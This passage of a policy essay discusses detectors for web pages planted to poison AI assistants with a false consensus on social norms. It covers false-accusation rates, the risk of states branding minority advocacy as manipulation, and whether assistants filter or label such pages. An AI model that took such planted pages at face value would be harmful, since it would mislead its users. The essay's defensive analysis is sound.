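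Even a fairly accurate detector could make more wrong accusations than right ones. Suppose 40 of 1,000 pages arguing for new norms are planted, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 36 planted pages and 48 honest ones, so 57% of its accusations would be wrong. Small groups that use AI to write their pages might be wrongly flagged more often, since Chu and colleagues' GEO detector raised more false alarms on AI-written text.

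The danger is greater when a state decides what counts as manipulation. A government that considers homosexuality unacceptable could describe a campaign for gay rights as an attempt to poison AI systems with a false consensus. When the United Nations launched its principles for information integrity, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a response to online lies that also vigorously defends human rights (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General launches UN Global Principles for Information Integrity*, 2024). These aims conflict when a government treats a minority's claim that attitudes are changing as a lie.

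Rules are safer if they target hidden payments, invented people and disguised copies, whatever view these promote. They should apply equally to those who defend an existing norm, since a group opposed to notetakers could pay people to say that everyone hates notetakers. Google's policy on borrowed reputation offers some protection by exempting opinion pieces and ordinary forum discussions. Google also notifies affected sites and lets them ask for reconsideration.

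Filters inside assistants are harder to challenge. A campaign group may never learn that an assistant has stopped using its page, and the assistant's users won't know that an argument is missing. The assistant could instead use the page and label it as the work of campaigners with a stake in the issue. A mistaken label would still do some harm, but users could read the argument and the group could see the label and dispute it.
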